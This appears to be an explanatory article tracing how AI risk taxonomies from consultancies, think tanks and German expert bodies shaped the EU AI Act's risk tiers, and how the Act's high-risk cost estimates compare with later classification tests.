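# How consultancy and policy white paper taxonomies of AI risk shaped regulatory categories

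## What is an AI risk taxonomy, and how can one enter the law?

An AI risk taxonomy sorts AI risks into kinds, such as misuse or accident, or sorts AI systems into levels of risk. Think tanks, expert commissions, standards bodies, universities, consultancies and AI companies write them, mostly as non-binding advice. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, set out to gather the existing schemes into one database, which has since grown to 1,725 entries from 74 documents, nearly all published after 2020. Some of these categories, or very similar ones, now appear in statutes. Under European law, for example, a company whose product counts as "high-risk" takes on duties and possible fines that a competitor just outside the category avoids.

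The European Union's AI Act is the most important statute in this history. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of national governments added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It has four risk tiers for AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices in the top tier, including social scoring. The second tier is high-risk systems, which must meet detailed requirements, and the third is systems with transparency duties only. The fourth is everything else, which the Act does not regulate. General-purpose models have separate rules, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models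 on 2 August 2025 and most other provisions on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts, citing late technical standards as one of the reasons. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), a chart by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for the listed uses would have begun.

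### Risk, hazard and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, which everyday speech mixes. *Safety aspects* (2014), a manual for people who write safety standards, defines all three. It was published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and is usually called Guide 51. Harm is injury to health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. A frayed cable, for example, is a hazard. Its risk depends on how often it sparks and how bad the shock would be, but also on circumstances outside the cable, such as how many people come near it and whether they can jump clear.

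In the simplest mathematical version, risk is probability times severity, added up over everyone exposed. For example, a large hiring system that wrongly rejects 1% of 100,000 applicants turns away 1,000 people unfairly, while a small one that wrongly rejects 5% of 200 turns away 10. If each wrong rejection is equally bad, the large system carries a hundred times the risk, even though its error rate is one-fifth as high.

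The calculation requires a number for severity, and nobody has a good one for many of the harms that a law on AI is supposed to prevent, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that lawmakers make a real choice when they treat harms as risks. That choice shifts attention from the injured person to populations and to things that officials can count. Regulators then usually try to fix a technology so that people can keep using it, when sometimes it might be better not to use it at all. Risk regulation also typically doesn't compensate anyone. Kaminski still thinks the approach may be a good enough fit in many ways, because harms from AI are often hard to trace to one culprit, which makes lawsuits after the event a weak substitute.

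The AI Act adopted the engineers' formula for risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 3*, the list of legal definitions, defines risk as the combination of the "probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of ...", but does not define harm or hazard. Guide 51 limits harm to health, property and the environment, whereas the Act also protects fundamental rights, so the formula now covers injuries it was not designed for.

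### One chatbot, sorted three ways

An AI risk taxonomy may sort kinds of harm, uses of a system, or capabilities of a model. Published taxonomies often look alike, as numbered lists or tiers, so readers can easily miss which of these each one sorts. Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a large language model and uses it to screen job applicants.

A taxonomy that sorts risks by harm has no single place for the chatbot. The repository of Slattery and colleagues has seven domains of harm with 24 subdomains, and the chatbot fits at least three of these subdomains: unfair discrimination, unequal performance across groups, and compromise of privacy. Slattery and colleagues also classify each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release. The chatbot is hard to place there too, because a biased score may come from the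 model, from the people who chose its training data, or from a recruiter who trusts it too much. Slattery and colleagues put 21% of the risks they coded under "other" because the source was ambiguous or lay in the interaction of people and machines. The company can use a scheme of this type as a checklist of what to look for, but the scheme does not establish how strictly a regulator should treat the product.

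If risks are sorted by use, the answer depends on what the employer does with the chatbot. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Under the European Commission's guidance on *Employment*, a system that scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview is high-risk, but one that finds free calendar slots and sends reminders is exempt because that is a narrow procedural task with no bearing on who gets the job. The same language model could run both systems, but the Act classifies each by its "intended purpose", as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents.

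Classifying AI by capability leaves out the people it affects, such as job applicants. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it does when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A model above that threshold stays in the class whether its customers use it to reject applicants or to write birthday verses. A small model tuned for reading CVs falls far below the threshold, though wrongly rejecting an applicant does the same harm. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

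Shared vocabulary hides such differences. "Privacy risk" can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government watches its citizens, as Slattery and colleagues point out. The difference is greater for "systemic risk", which has two nearly opposite meanings. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term for risks that arise as AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities". In the AI Act, it means a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn readers about this difference in their glossary.

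### Who writes taxonomies, and for whom

Consultancies sell advice to companies that want to know what may go wrong for them, or to public authorities that need a study, and the client sets the question. Think tanks are funded by grants, donations, memberships or contracts, and most exist to influence policy. They are hard to separate from academic research. For example, Risto Uuk, a co-author of *The AI Risk Repository*, lists affiliations with the University of Leuven and with the Brussels office of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI.

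Expert commissions work under a government mandate. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the UK government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and a secretariat inside the UK's AI Security Institute. The report aims to gather evidence for policymakers without recommending specific policies, according to the Australian Government's web page on the project, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Legislative drafters can still borrow categories from a report that makes no recommendations.

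ISO and IEC are federations of national standards bodies. Their committees write the texts, and at least 75% of the member bodies that vote must approve a guide such as Guide 51. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Kaminski classes it as enterprise risk management, which is how a firm manages its own risks. AI companies write scales for rating how dangerous their own models are. They know those models better than outsiders do, and a law based on such a scale would bind them.

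### Channels into law

The most direct route into law is a commissioned study. A ministry or the European Commission sets the questions, a contractor collects data and compares options, and officials use the results in the impact assessment that goes with a bill. For the AI Act, the Commission hired the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. An expert group works less closely with the drafters. Its members negotiate a report, the government publishes it, and officials decide how much of it to use. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, one such group, proposed a five-level scale of criticality for algorithms in 2019.

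Drafters may also copy a definition without any meeting or payment. The AI Act's definition of risk is the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51 with the word "an" added. This is ordinary practice because using a tested definition avoids an argument, but it can carry over assumptions that suited machinery and toys.

Standards enter the law differently, because the law gives force to a text that legislators did not write. Under the AI Act, the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on given requirements. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a finished standard, it becomes a harmonised standard, and courts and regulators must presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirement. For most firms, the standards committee's reading of a vague phrase in the statute becomes the working rule. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management,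 appeared in October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing.

Categories also spread through people who work on more than one document. Bengio chaired both the safety report and one of the working groups that wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act. Someone who has spent a year sorting risks for one committee will probably draw on that work in the next.

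### How to show influence

Copied wording, such as the AI Act's definition of risk, is the best evidence that a law drew on an earlier text. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, credits the definition to the 1999 edition of Guide 51, a quarter of a century before the Act. In the text that the Parliament took into negotiations in 2023, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, the definition appears as point "1a". That number marks an insertion between existing points, so the definition was added during the parliamentary stage. Guide 51 and the Act also both use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and explain it as use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. These matches document a link, but the exact path is less certain. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 already contained the same definition of risk, and a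 parliamentary drafter could have taken it from there without opening Guide 51.

A citation is the next strongest evidence. It proves that the drafters knew of a report, but the report may not have influenced them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites McKinsey's survey *The State of AI in 2025*, but that is no reason to think McKinsey supplied its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A contract proves that officials paid for a piece of work and could have used it, but an option-by-option comparison is needed to show whether they did. Shared authors are weaker evidence still, because the field is small and the same specialists sit on many panels. Stephen Casper of MIT is an author of both the repository and the safety report, yet the two works divide the subject quite differently.

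The weakest evidence of influence is resemblance, where two texts have similar categories but no shared wording, citation, contract or person connects them. Anyone with few inspectors and many products will think of sorting the products into high and low risk, so two texts may arrive at similar risk tiers independently. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation when both texts contain the same arbitrary number or odd exception.

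Two documents may also resemble each other because both draw on a third. Kaminski describes the draft AI Act as built on the framework of EU product-safety law, and the EU's 2016 data-protection regulation already required impact assessments for "high risk" processing. The phrase "high-risk" in both a 2019 think-tank paper and the 2024 Act could come from that regulation.

The law may also influence the report, as it clearly did where the safety report's glossary quotes the Act on systemic risk. In other cases, publication dates can be misleading because the Commission's draft was public for more than three years before the final Act appeared. A 2022 consultancy paper that sorts AI into "unacceptable", "high" and "limited" risk may only summarize the 2021 proposal, even though it predates the 2024 statute.

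## Where did the European Union's risk levels come from?

The AI Act's four risk tiers have German precursors. In January 2019, two computer scientists proposed five classes for regulating algorithms in a report for a consumer federation. That October, an expert commission advising the German government published a similar pyramid of five levels, with no special duties at the base and a ban at the tip. The European Commission knew this pyramid, and the one it drew in 2021 to explain its own bill looks much like it. But in between, the European Commission proposed a scheme with only two levels, so the tiers did not simply pass from one document to the next.

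### Five classes for a consumer federation

The consumer federation vzbv is the umbrella organisation of German consumer groups and lobbies in Berlin and Brussels. In 2019 it published Krafft and Zweig's *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*. The report dealt with programs that turn information about a person into a number, such as a credit score or an insurance class, and focused on those that learn their rules from data. Krafft and Zweig argued that watching all of these programs closely would not be worthwhile, so the heaviest duties should fall on as few systems as possible.

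The two axes of their chart are the harm that wrong decisions could do and how easily people can get a second assessment.

Harm here means the total harm to individuals plus the harm to society, which can grow faster than the number of people affected. Krafft and Zweig illustrated this with the software that assigns airline seats. A survey found that 35% of Ryanair customers who did not pay extra sat apart from their group, compared with an average of 18% across airlines. This is a nuisance for each passenger, but according to a study by the Royal Aeronautical Society, separated families run towards each other in an evacuation, sometimes against the flow, and can slow everyone's escape.

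The second axis is how easily people can switch to another provider or contest a system's decisions. Shoppers who dislike one shop's recommendations can go to another, but taxpayers cannot choose another tax office. Krafft and Zweig accepted a right of appeal as a substitute for competition. Some German states, for example, already check tax returns automatically, and taxpayers who object are referred to a human official. An operator can therefore lower a system's risk on this axis by adding a right of appeal, without changing its code.

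Krafft and Zweig placed product recommendations in the green corner of the chart and China's planned citizen score, which would reward or punish people for their behaviour, in the red corner. They put the score there because it could do great harm and nobody could get a second assessment. They admitted that the Chinese government would place it elsewhere. To deal with such disagreements, they suggested that all the main parties settle each placement together in a workshop.

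They then divided the chart into five classes, numbered 0 to 4, and said this division had held up in several years of discussion with other experts. The same kind of recommendation algorithm can fall into any of the classes. An algorithm that picks clothing advertisements belongs in class 0. They put Google's search engine in class 1, at least for filter bubbles, because a 2017 study of results donated by more than 4,000 volunteers had found hardly any personalisation. YouTube's autoplay function is more dangerous for toddlers than for adults, even with the same software and data, because toddlers cannot stop a disturbing video.

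### The German government's five levels

The German government set up the Data Ethics Commission in July 2018 and gave it a year. Its 16 members published their opinion in October 2019. They ranked algorithmic systems by "criticality", or potential for harm, based on the severity and likelihood of that harm. Severity covered the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society. Likelihood depended partly on the system itself, including its role in the decision, the complexity of the decision and whether anyone could reverse the effects.

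The Data Ethics Commission left the scoring to the legislator, who was to write one scheme for all algorithmic systems. It also recommended putting the scale into a new EU regulation, with further rules for particular sectors.

| Step | Krafft and Zweig, January 2019 | Data Ethics Commission, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Class 0: no standing duties, but an investigation if someone suspects harm | Level 1, zero or negligible potential for harm: no special measures |
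| Second | Class 1: the operator names its learning method and quality measures, and lets outsiders test the system as a black box | Level 2, some potential for harm: measures such as a published risk assessment, disclosure to regulators and later audits |
| Third | Class 2: the operator also describes all input data, and others can check its claims about quality | Level 3, regular or significant potential for harm: possibly approval before use |
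| Fourth | Class 3: experts can follow and check everything in a reasonable time | Level 4, serious potential for harm: possibly a live interface for constant oversight |
| Highest | Class 4: no learning system, unless its overall benefit is provably high enough | Level 5, untenable potential for harm: complete or partial ban |

The two scales match at the ends but not in the middle steps. Krafft and Zweig raised the demands for transparency from class to class, while the Data Ethics Commission added powers for regulators. The Commission also widened the subject from learning systems to all algorithms. It put everything on a single scale, so the second assessment no longer had its own axis, though traces of it remain in the criteria, which include reversibility and the operator's market power. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, objected in its *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten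 und den Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020) that the scale covered too much, since even the algorithm in a vending machine would have a potential for harm.

The executive summary of the government experts' opinion has no footnotes and gives no source for the five levels. However, the membership list includes Klaus Müller, the executive director of vzbv, which published its five classes while the experts were at work. The opinion and the vzbv report also share, in similar words, the less obvious ideas that an assessment must cover the whole social and technical system around the software and that harm to society may go far beyond the sum of the harms to individuals. Given the documented link through Müller, these shared ideas make it likely that the experts used the report. They could still have got the number five another way, since Krafft and Zweig had been discussing their classes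 with other specialists, and there were few German specialists in this field.

### Only two levels in the White Paper

Another member, Paul Nemitz, was a principal adviser in the European Commission's department for justice and consumers. He connected the German scale directly to Brussels, although the department for digital policy led the work on the AI Act. The consumer federation vzbv also lobbied for the scale. Its *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019), dated the same day as the German opinion, addressed demands to European legislators. In April 2020, vzbv's first *Evaluierung* (2020) assessed how far the German government and the European Commission had followed the advice, and further assessments came that October and a year later.

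In the first European document, the White Paper on AI of February 2020, the European Commission mentioned the German five-level system but proposed only to separate high-risk applications from all others. The White Paper was a consultation paper that preceded the bill. An application would generally be high-risk only if it belonged to a listed sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment system would normally not qualify, because a scheduling fault rarely endangers anyone. Recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, would count as high-risk in every sector. Providers of all other applications could apply for a voluntary label.

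Requiring both conditions made the scheme predictable for companies, most of which could tell from their sector alone that the rules did not apply to them. It also created gaps, because if finance were not listed, a credit-scoring program would be exempt however many people it wrongly rejected. Under the German scale, someone would have had to assess the program's potential for harm whatever its sector.

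The White Paper cites the German experts' five risk levels but does not adopt them, leaving out the ban, the middle levels and the common scoring scheme. It keeps the principle that duties should grow with risk, but this need not have come from the German experts, because the European Commission's own High-Level Expert Group on AI had recommended it in June 2019, four months before they did.

According to vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021), the German government then replied to the White Paper by favouring a somewhat finer-grained approach with more risk levels, although it was as reluctant as the European Commission to make transparency duties binding. The German scale could have regained influence after February 2020 through this reply, but the reply was one opinion among many in the consultation and did not settle the matter.

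### The 2021 bill and its pyramid

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a bill that would ban four practices, including social scoring by public authorities. The next level down covered high-risk systems, which were either safety parts of regulated products or on a list of uses in eight areas. The bill dropped the White Paper's double test of sector and use, and recruitment, which had needed an exception in the White Paper, became an ordinary entry on the list. A short chapter required disclosure for systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators.

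The memorandum attached to the bill distinguishes three levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, and low or minimal risk. The pyramid diagram that the European Commission put on its website to explain the bill has four. The extra level, "limited risk", sits between high and minimal risk and covers the disclosure duties.

Gil Gasiola, a legal scholar in Karlsruhe, suggests in the 2025 article *Rebuilding the pyramid* that the German model may have inspired both the EU's risk levels and the pyramid used to illustrate them. The European Commission mentioned the five-level German system in its impact assessment for the bill, and the consultants' supporting study, completed in the same month as the proposal, reproduces the German pyramid in full. But Gil Gasiola notes that the Commission never names the German scale as its source.

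The citation documents a link, and the evidence is stronger than in the White Paper because the resulting scheme resembles the cited one, but it does not prove influence. Pyramids have been a standard picture in regulatory theory since the early 1990s, when Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite drew one for sanctions, with persuasion at the base and the loss of a licence at the tip. The ban on social scoring also has several possible sources. Krafft and Zweig had put China's score in their red corner, the High-Level Expert Group had recommended a ban on mass scoring, and newspapers were widely covering China at the time.

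Germany's Data Ethics Commission wanted a scheme for assessing the severity and likelihood of harm from each application. The European Commission instead made that judgement once for whole groups of uses and listed the results in the bill. Gil Gasiola calls this an abstract risk assessment because it cannot take account of a particular system's features. Providers can read a list faster than they can carry out an assessment, but the list may overstate or understate the risk of their own product.

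The bill required the European Commission to weigh severity, reversibility and people's ability to opt out of a decision, among other factors, before adding a new use to the list. These factors did not affect the tier of an individual system. For example, an employer that offered every rejected applicant a prompt human review would have moved towards the green corner of Krafft and Zweig's chart, but its recruitment software would have remained high-risk under the bill.

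### A matrix as an alternative

Some researchers thought algorithms had too many forms and uses to be ranked on a single scale. In *Ein KI-TÜV für Europa*, the lawyer Ferdinand Müller presented a matrix as an alternative to the German pyramid. He had developed it with the computer scientist Martin Schüßler and the biologist and computer scientist Elsa Kirchner. The piece appeared in the 2019/2020 annual report of the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on digital society. Its title alludes to the TÜV, the German bodies that inspect cars and machines.

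The matrix replaces severity and likelihood with system-related risk and application-related risk. System-related risk comes from the algorithm, the model or the training data. It is high if the results are biased, people cannot interpret them, or the system keeps learning while in use. Application-related risk comes from the system's purpose. For example, a program that estimates whether an offender will reoffend affects different rights from one that trades shares. Systems in the green area need comparatively little regulation, while those in the yellow to red area need demanding rules, such as operator liability with compulsory insurance.

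The English version, the Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* (2021), uses a dating app as one of its two examples. It rates the app's system-related risk as high because the app uses so many parameters that people can hardly interpret its suggestions. It rates the application-related risk as low because users joined voluntarily and have no physical or financial damage to fear, and it places the app in the green area. This verdict is generous because it counts only physical and financial damage. Dating apps also hold data on sexual orientation, and a leak could do serious harm in some countries and families.

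The other example is COMPAS, a program that judges in the United States have used in bail and probation decisions to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. The application-related risk is high because a person's freedom is at stake and defendants cannot avoid an assessment the state imposes. The system-related risk is also high, because COMPAS uses 137 parameters and researchers found in 2016 that it too often wrongly predicted reoffending by people of colour. Another group reduced the distortion and made the results easier to understand by using fewer parameters. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, such changes could in theory move COMPAS from the red area to the yellow.

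A better design therefore improves a system's rating in the matrix but not its tier in the 2021 bill. The bill listed software for predicting reoffending as high-risk whether it used 137 parameters or two. Its duties on data quality, transparency and accuracy dealt with many of the same system-related problems, but only after the software's use had decided its tier. The matrix's drawback is that someone must measure the quality of the design, and experts dispute even the COMPAS result. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for black and white defendants. Mathematicians later proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both this standard and equal rates of false alarms. Where COMPAS falls on the system axis therefore depends on which definition of fairness the regulator chooses.

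The matrix already existed as an alternative, but there is no sign that the European Commission considered it.

### Would the system axis have covered general-purpose models?

Gil Gasiola notes that the 2021 bill contained no rules for general-purpose AI models. This may be because it lacked a system-related axis. Software can't be classified by its purpose when it has no particular purpose. If the scheme had also considered the model itself, assessment could at least have begun before anyone built a product on it.

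The history does not fit this explanation well, because no earlier version of the European scheme had such an axis for the European Commission to drop. Both of Krafft and Zweig's axes describe software in its surroundings, and they argued that the same algorithm can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel reached a similar conclusion in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, a German white paper on criticality. The Data Ethics Commission did mention properties of the system, but only as one influence on the likelihood of harm from an application. Classification by use was a deliberate choice, and there were good reasons for it given the software of 2019.

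The matrix would not have solved the problem either. An assessor needs a value on both axes to place a system on it, and a model without an application has only one, so it would occupy a whole row, from green to red. The dating app stays in the green area despite its high system-related risk, which shows how little that risk matters by itself. The system axis measures bias, opacity and learning during use, rather than what a model can do, which became the basis of the later rules. A simple but badly biased scoring program could rank higher on this axis than a very capable language model.

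By 2021 the European scheme classified AI systems only by their intended purpose, so a model supplied for any purpose could fall outside it. A company that built a recruitment tool on such a model would have had to meet the high-risk duties, including those on training data, even if only the model's developer had access to the data. The drafters might have noticed this gap earlier if the scheme had included a system axis. But they would still have had to invent a separate set of duties for model developers, because neither the German scale nor the matrix contained one.

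### What the pyramid gets wrong

The European Commission kept using the pyramid after the law had changed. Gil Gasiola notes that the Commission's website still used it to explain the Act in June 2025, and that most legal scholars had adopted it with little criticism. He accepts that every AI system belongs to exactly one risk level, but argues that the pyramid shows the wrong set of levels. Of those shown, the Act explicitly defines only "high-risk".

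The pyramid's main mistake is its "limited risk" slice. According to Gil Gasiola, the transparency duties apply alongside the risk levels and are not a level themselves. The recruitment chatbot from the previous section is a high-risk system, but its provider must also ensure that applicants know they are dealing with an AI system. A provider that takes the pyramid literally has to choose one slice, so it may overlook the disclosure if it chooses "high risk", or nearly all its other duties if it chooses "limited risk" because the product is a chatbot.

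The pyramid also lacks a level for exempt systems in a high-risk area, such as the interview-scheduling tool. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the provider of such a system to document why it is exempt and to register it. These duties are much lighter than those for high-risk systems but heavier than those at the base of the pyramid, so Gil Gasiola adds a separate "non-high risk" level. The 2024 text also applied a general duty at the base, requiring providers and users to ensure that their staff understood AI.

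The tip of the pyramid, which represents banned practices, does not show the exceptions to the bans. Gil Gasiola distinguishes two kinds. In the first, legislators accept a serious risk because another interest outweighs it, as when police may use live facial recognition to search for an abducted child. In the second, a practice resembles a banned one but lacks the excessive risk that justified the ban. An exempted system is still regulated. Live facial recognition, for instance, is classed as high-risk when the police may use it. This movement between levels is hard to show with stacked layers. Gil Gasiola replaces the pyramid with a chain of yes-or-no questions that assigns each system to a single level and leaves the transparency duties outside the chain.

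The European Commission's pyramid also leaves out general-purpose models. The German experts' pyramid, which the Commission may have borrowed, matched their proposal better because the proposal defined five levels. The Commission's text has only one defined level, along with a list of bans and a separate chapter on disclosure.

### Risk levels as market policy

Regine Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"*, explains the risk levels without attributing them to borrowed ideas. She describes the European approach as risk-based in name only. She argues that existing theories, which treat risk-based regulation as either rational problem-solving or a search for legitimacy, do not fully explain why it attracted the European Commission. Drawing on a large sample of documents and interviews with experts, she concludes that risk analysis helped the Commission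 create a common and competitive European market for AI.

On this account, the tiers mainly served to divide up an uncertain field. The European Commission could ban a few practices as incompatible with European values and promise tight control of a second group. Paul adds that this control was tight "at least discursively", meaning in how officials talked about it. Together, the two measures were meant to brand European AI as advanced technology that buyers anywhere could trust. Most other products could then go on sale with few obligations.

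Her explanation fits several facts that borrowing does not explain. The European Commission knew the German scale both in February 2020, when it proposed two levels, and in April 2021, when it proposed more, so knowledge of the scale cannot explain the change. Both proposals left most AI products free of binding duties, as one would expect from an institution that wanted the market to grow. A fixed list also suits that aim, because companies can plan around a list more easily than around case-by-case scoring.

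Documents are weak evidence of such a motive, however. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which lets the Union harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market, so the European Commission had to justify the bill in those terms whatever its officials privately cared about most. There is also a simpler, legal reason for having levels. Gil Gasiola points out that the Act defines AI so broadly that it covers many harmless programs, while EU law forbids burdens greater than a measure needs to achieve its aim. Once the drafters had chosen a broad definition, they almost had to apply stricter rules to some systems and lighter rules to others.

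The German scale remains the closest known model for the bill's four levels, its pyramid and the ban at the top, none of which the treaty or the market required. The best place to look for its effect is the fourteen months between the White Paper and the bill, when officials added the ban and dropped the test of sector and use. Internal drafts from that period would show whether they worked from the German pyramid or added it to the file after settling on their own levels.

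## Did the high-risk category turn out as predicted?

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. It had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses, and it gave no data to support the range. In a later classification of real systems, 18% were clearly high-risk and another 40% were unclear. The duties for high-risk systems have still not taken effect, so nobody can yet count the systems that providers will treat as high-risk.

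### A study that arrived with the bill

The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act compared the costs and benefits of several options. The think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone collected evidence for it under a standing contract with the Commission's department for digital policy, according to CEPS's project page, *Study to support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*.

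The final report, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), has four parts. It first reviews the harm AI can do to fundamental rights and safety, and concludes that the risks depend heavily on the context and the specific use. It then compares national schemes, including the German five-level scale. Next, it analyses the public consultation on the White Paper, which drew 408 position papers and 6,667 answers to open questions. Finally, it estimates what companies would spend to comply.

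Many who sent in position papers considered the definition of "high-risk" the most important point. At least 74 of the 408 papers called it unclear or in need of improvement. Some respondents found it too broad and others too narrow. Many thought having only high and low risk was too simple, and some proposed more levels. These responses are another possible source, besides the German scale, of the extra tiers in the 2021 bill.

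The finished report came too late to shape those tiers. Renda and colleagues completed the manuscript in April 2021, and the European Commission's web page *Study supporting the impact assessment of the AI regulation* (2021) dates its publication to 21 April, the same day as the bill. But officials had seen parts of the work earlier. Renda and colleagues had discussed cost estimates with outside experts at a workshop on 7 October, and the reviewers of the draft impact assessment knew of a "supporting study" by March 2021.

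The European Commission wrote in its impact assessment that it took its cost estimates from the study's fourth chapter. The study's link to the list of high-risk uses is much weaker. Officials screened a larger pool of uses drawn from the European Parliament's proposals, an ISO report, the consultation and additional research. The contractors' analysis of the consultation may have helped with that, but they did not draw up a list, and they estimated the category's cost before other people had set its boundaries.

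### How the cost model works

Renda and colleagues based their model on a hypothetical product, the "AI unit", which costs €170,000 to develop. They based this price on guides published by a marketing agency and two software firms. A system that costs €340,000 counts as two units. They divided the value of the European AI market by the price of a unit to get the number of units, then multiplied that number by the compliance cost per unit.

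Suppose the recruitment chatbot from earlier cost exactly €170,000. Its provider would have to meet the five requirements in the White Paper. Renda and colleagues broke each into tasks, such as filling in forms or checking data, and estimated the minutes each task would take. They priced the time at €32 an hour and added purchases such as security tests. Their estimates were:

- training data: €2,763
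- documents and record-keeping: €4,390
- information for users: €3,627
- human oversight: €7,764
- robustness and accuracy: €10,733

The total is €29,277, about 17% of the development cost. Most experts at the October workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The estimate also excludes fees for outside lawyers and consultants, because these vary so much from firm to firm.

Renda and colleagues calculated the total compliance cost from two market forecasts. The higher one put European spending on AI at €66.3 billion in 2025, or about 390,000 units, which would cost €11.4 billion to bring into compliance. They subtracted 36% because many firms would do some of this work without a law, which left €7.3 billion. They then assumed that only 10% of AI would be high-risk, which reduced the total to €726 million. Using the lower forecast, the total was €347 million.

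They gave no source for the 10%. They wrote that the actual proportion "is unknown and will depend on the definition of high-risk ...". They also expected the law to reduce the share, because some companies would avoid building regulated products. Several small firms had told them this in interviews.

### Where 5 to 15 per cent came from

The European Commission acknowledged that it could not estimate the costs precisely until the legislator had decided the list of high-risk applications. But because high-risk classification would depend on "exceptional circumstances", it said "one could estimate that no more than 5% to 15%" of all applications would be affected.

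The assessment gives no other argument for the range, and cites no survey of AI products or count of the uses then under discussion. The range describes how small the drafters meant the category to be, which is a reasonable aim for a law but can't be evidence of what the law will cover. A few paragraphs later, the calculation of verification costs drops the tentative wording and states that 5% to 15% of applications "are estimated" to be high-risk. The assessment also states that the vast majority of small firms would not be affected at all.

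The contractors' 10% is the midpoint of the range. Either figure could have been based on the other, or both could have come from a conversation between officials and contractors. Neither document explains the match.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal European Commission body, reviews impact assessments before a bill can go ahead. In its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the Board rejected the first draft after a meeting in December 2020. Among other faults, it found that the draft did not show how high the costs were for the kinds of AI the law would regulate. It also asked for a "clear definition and substantiation" of the list of high-risk systems. The second opinion, published with the bill, was positive but still criticised the cost figures and asked where and why they differed from the supporting study.

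Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of compliance at €18,629 per unit after their discount. The European Commission used the same tables but estimated €6,000 to €7,000, about a third as much. It left out the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy because a competent firm has to make its product work anyway, and it assigned the €7,764 for human oversight to the system's users. That left about €10,800 before any discount, and the Commission counted roughly two-thirds of it as a real extra cost. The published assessment explains both omissions. Leaving out robustness and accuracy is fair for careful firms, but a firm that had not tested its product properly would have to pay that cost in full.

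### Testing the estimate on real systems

The best-known test came from appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI in business and has large companies as partners. In 2023 it tried to classify 106 AI systems under the draft Act, all of them for company functions such as human resources and accounting. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide on the remaining 40%.

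The true share in this sample is therefore between 18% and 58%. If the unclear systems split in the same proportion as the clear ones, the share would be 30%, twice the top of the European Commission's range. But there is no particular reason to expect that split, since borderline cases may differ from clear ones.

Even the 18% is weaker evidence against the estimate than it looks. An 18% result from a random sample of 106 systems would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so it would be consistent with a true share of 15%. This sample was not random, and tools for ordinary company departments are a poor guide to AI in policing, border control or medical devices. The classification also preceded the final text of the Act, which added an exemption for minor tasks. appliedAI's partners would benefit from a narrower category, and that interest matters most in borderline cases,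 where the classification depends on how strictly someone reads the draft.

The 40% of systems that could not be classified is harder to dismiss, because the people classifying them worked with AI and had the legal text in front of them. A provider who cannot classify a system has to either pay for compliance that may be unnecessary or risk a fine. Respondents to the White Paper had complained about the same uncertainty three years earlier.

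### What different shares would cost

The model's total rises in proportion to the share of high-risk systems. In the European Commission's version, each percentage point adds about €30 million a year. In the contractors' version, it adds €73 million, or €114 million without the discount for work that firms would do anyway. The table gives the total for several shares in 2025, using the higher market forecast. The 18% and 58% shares are the lower and upper ends of appliedAI's result.

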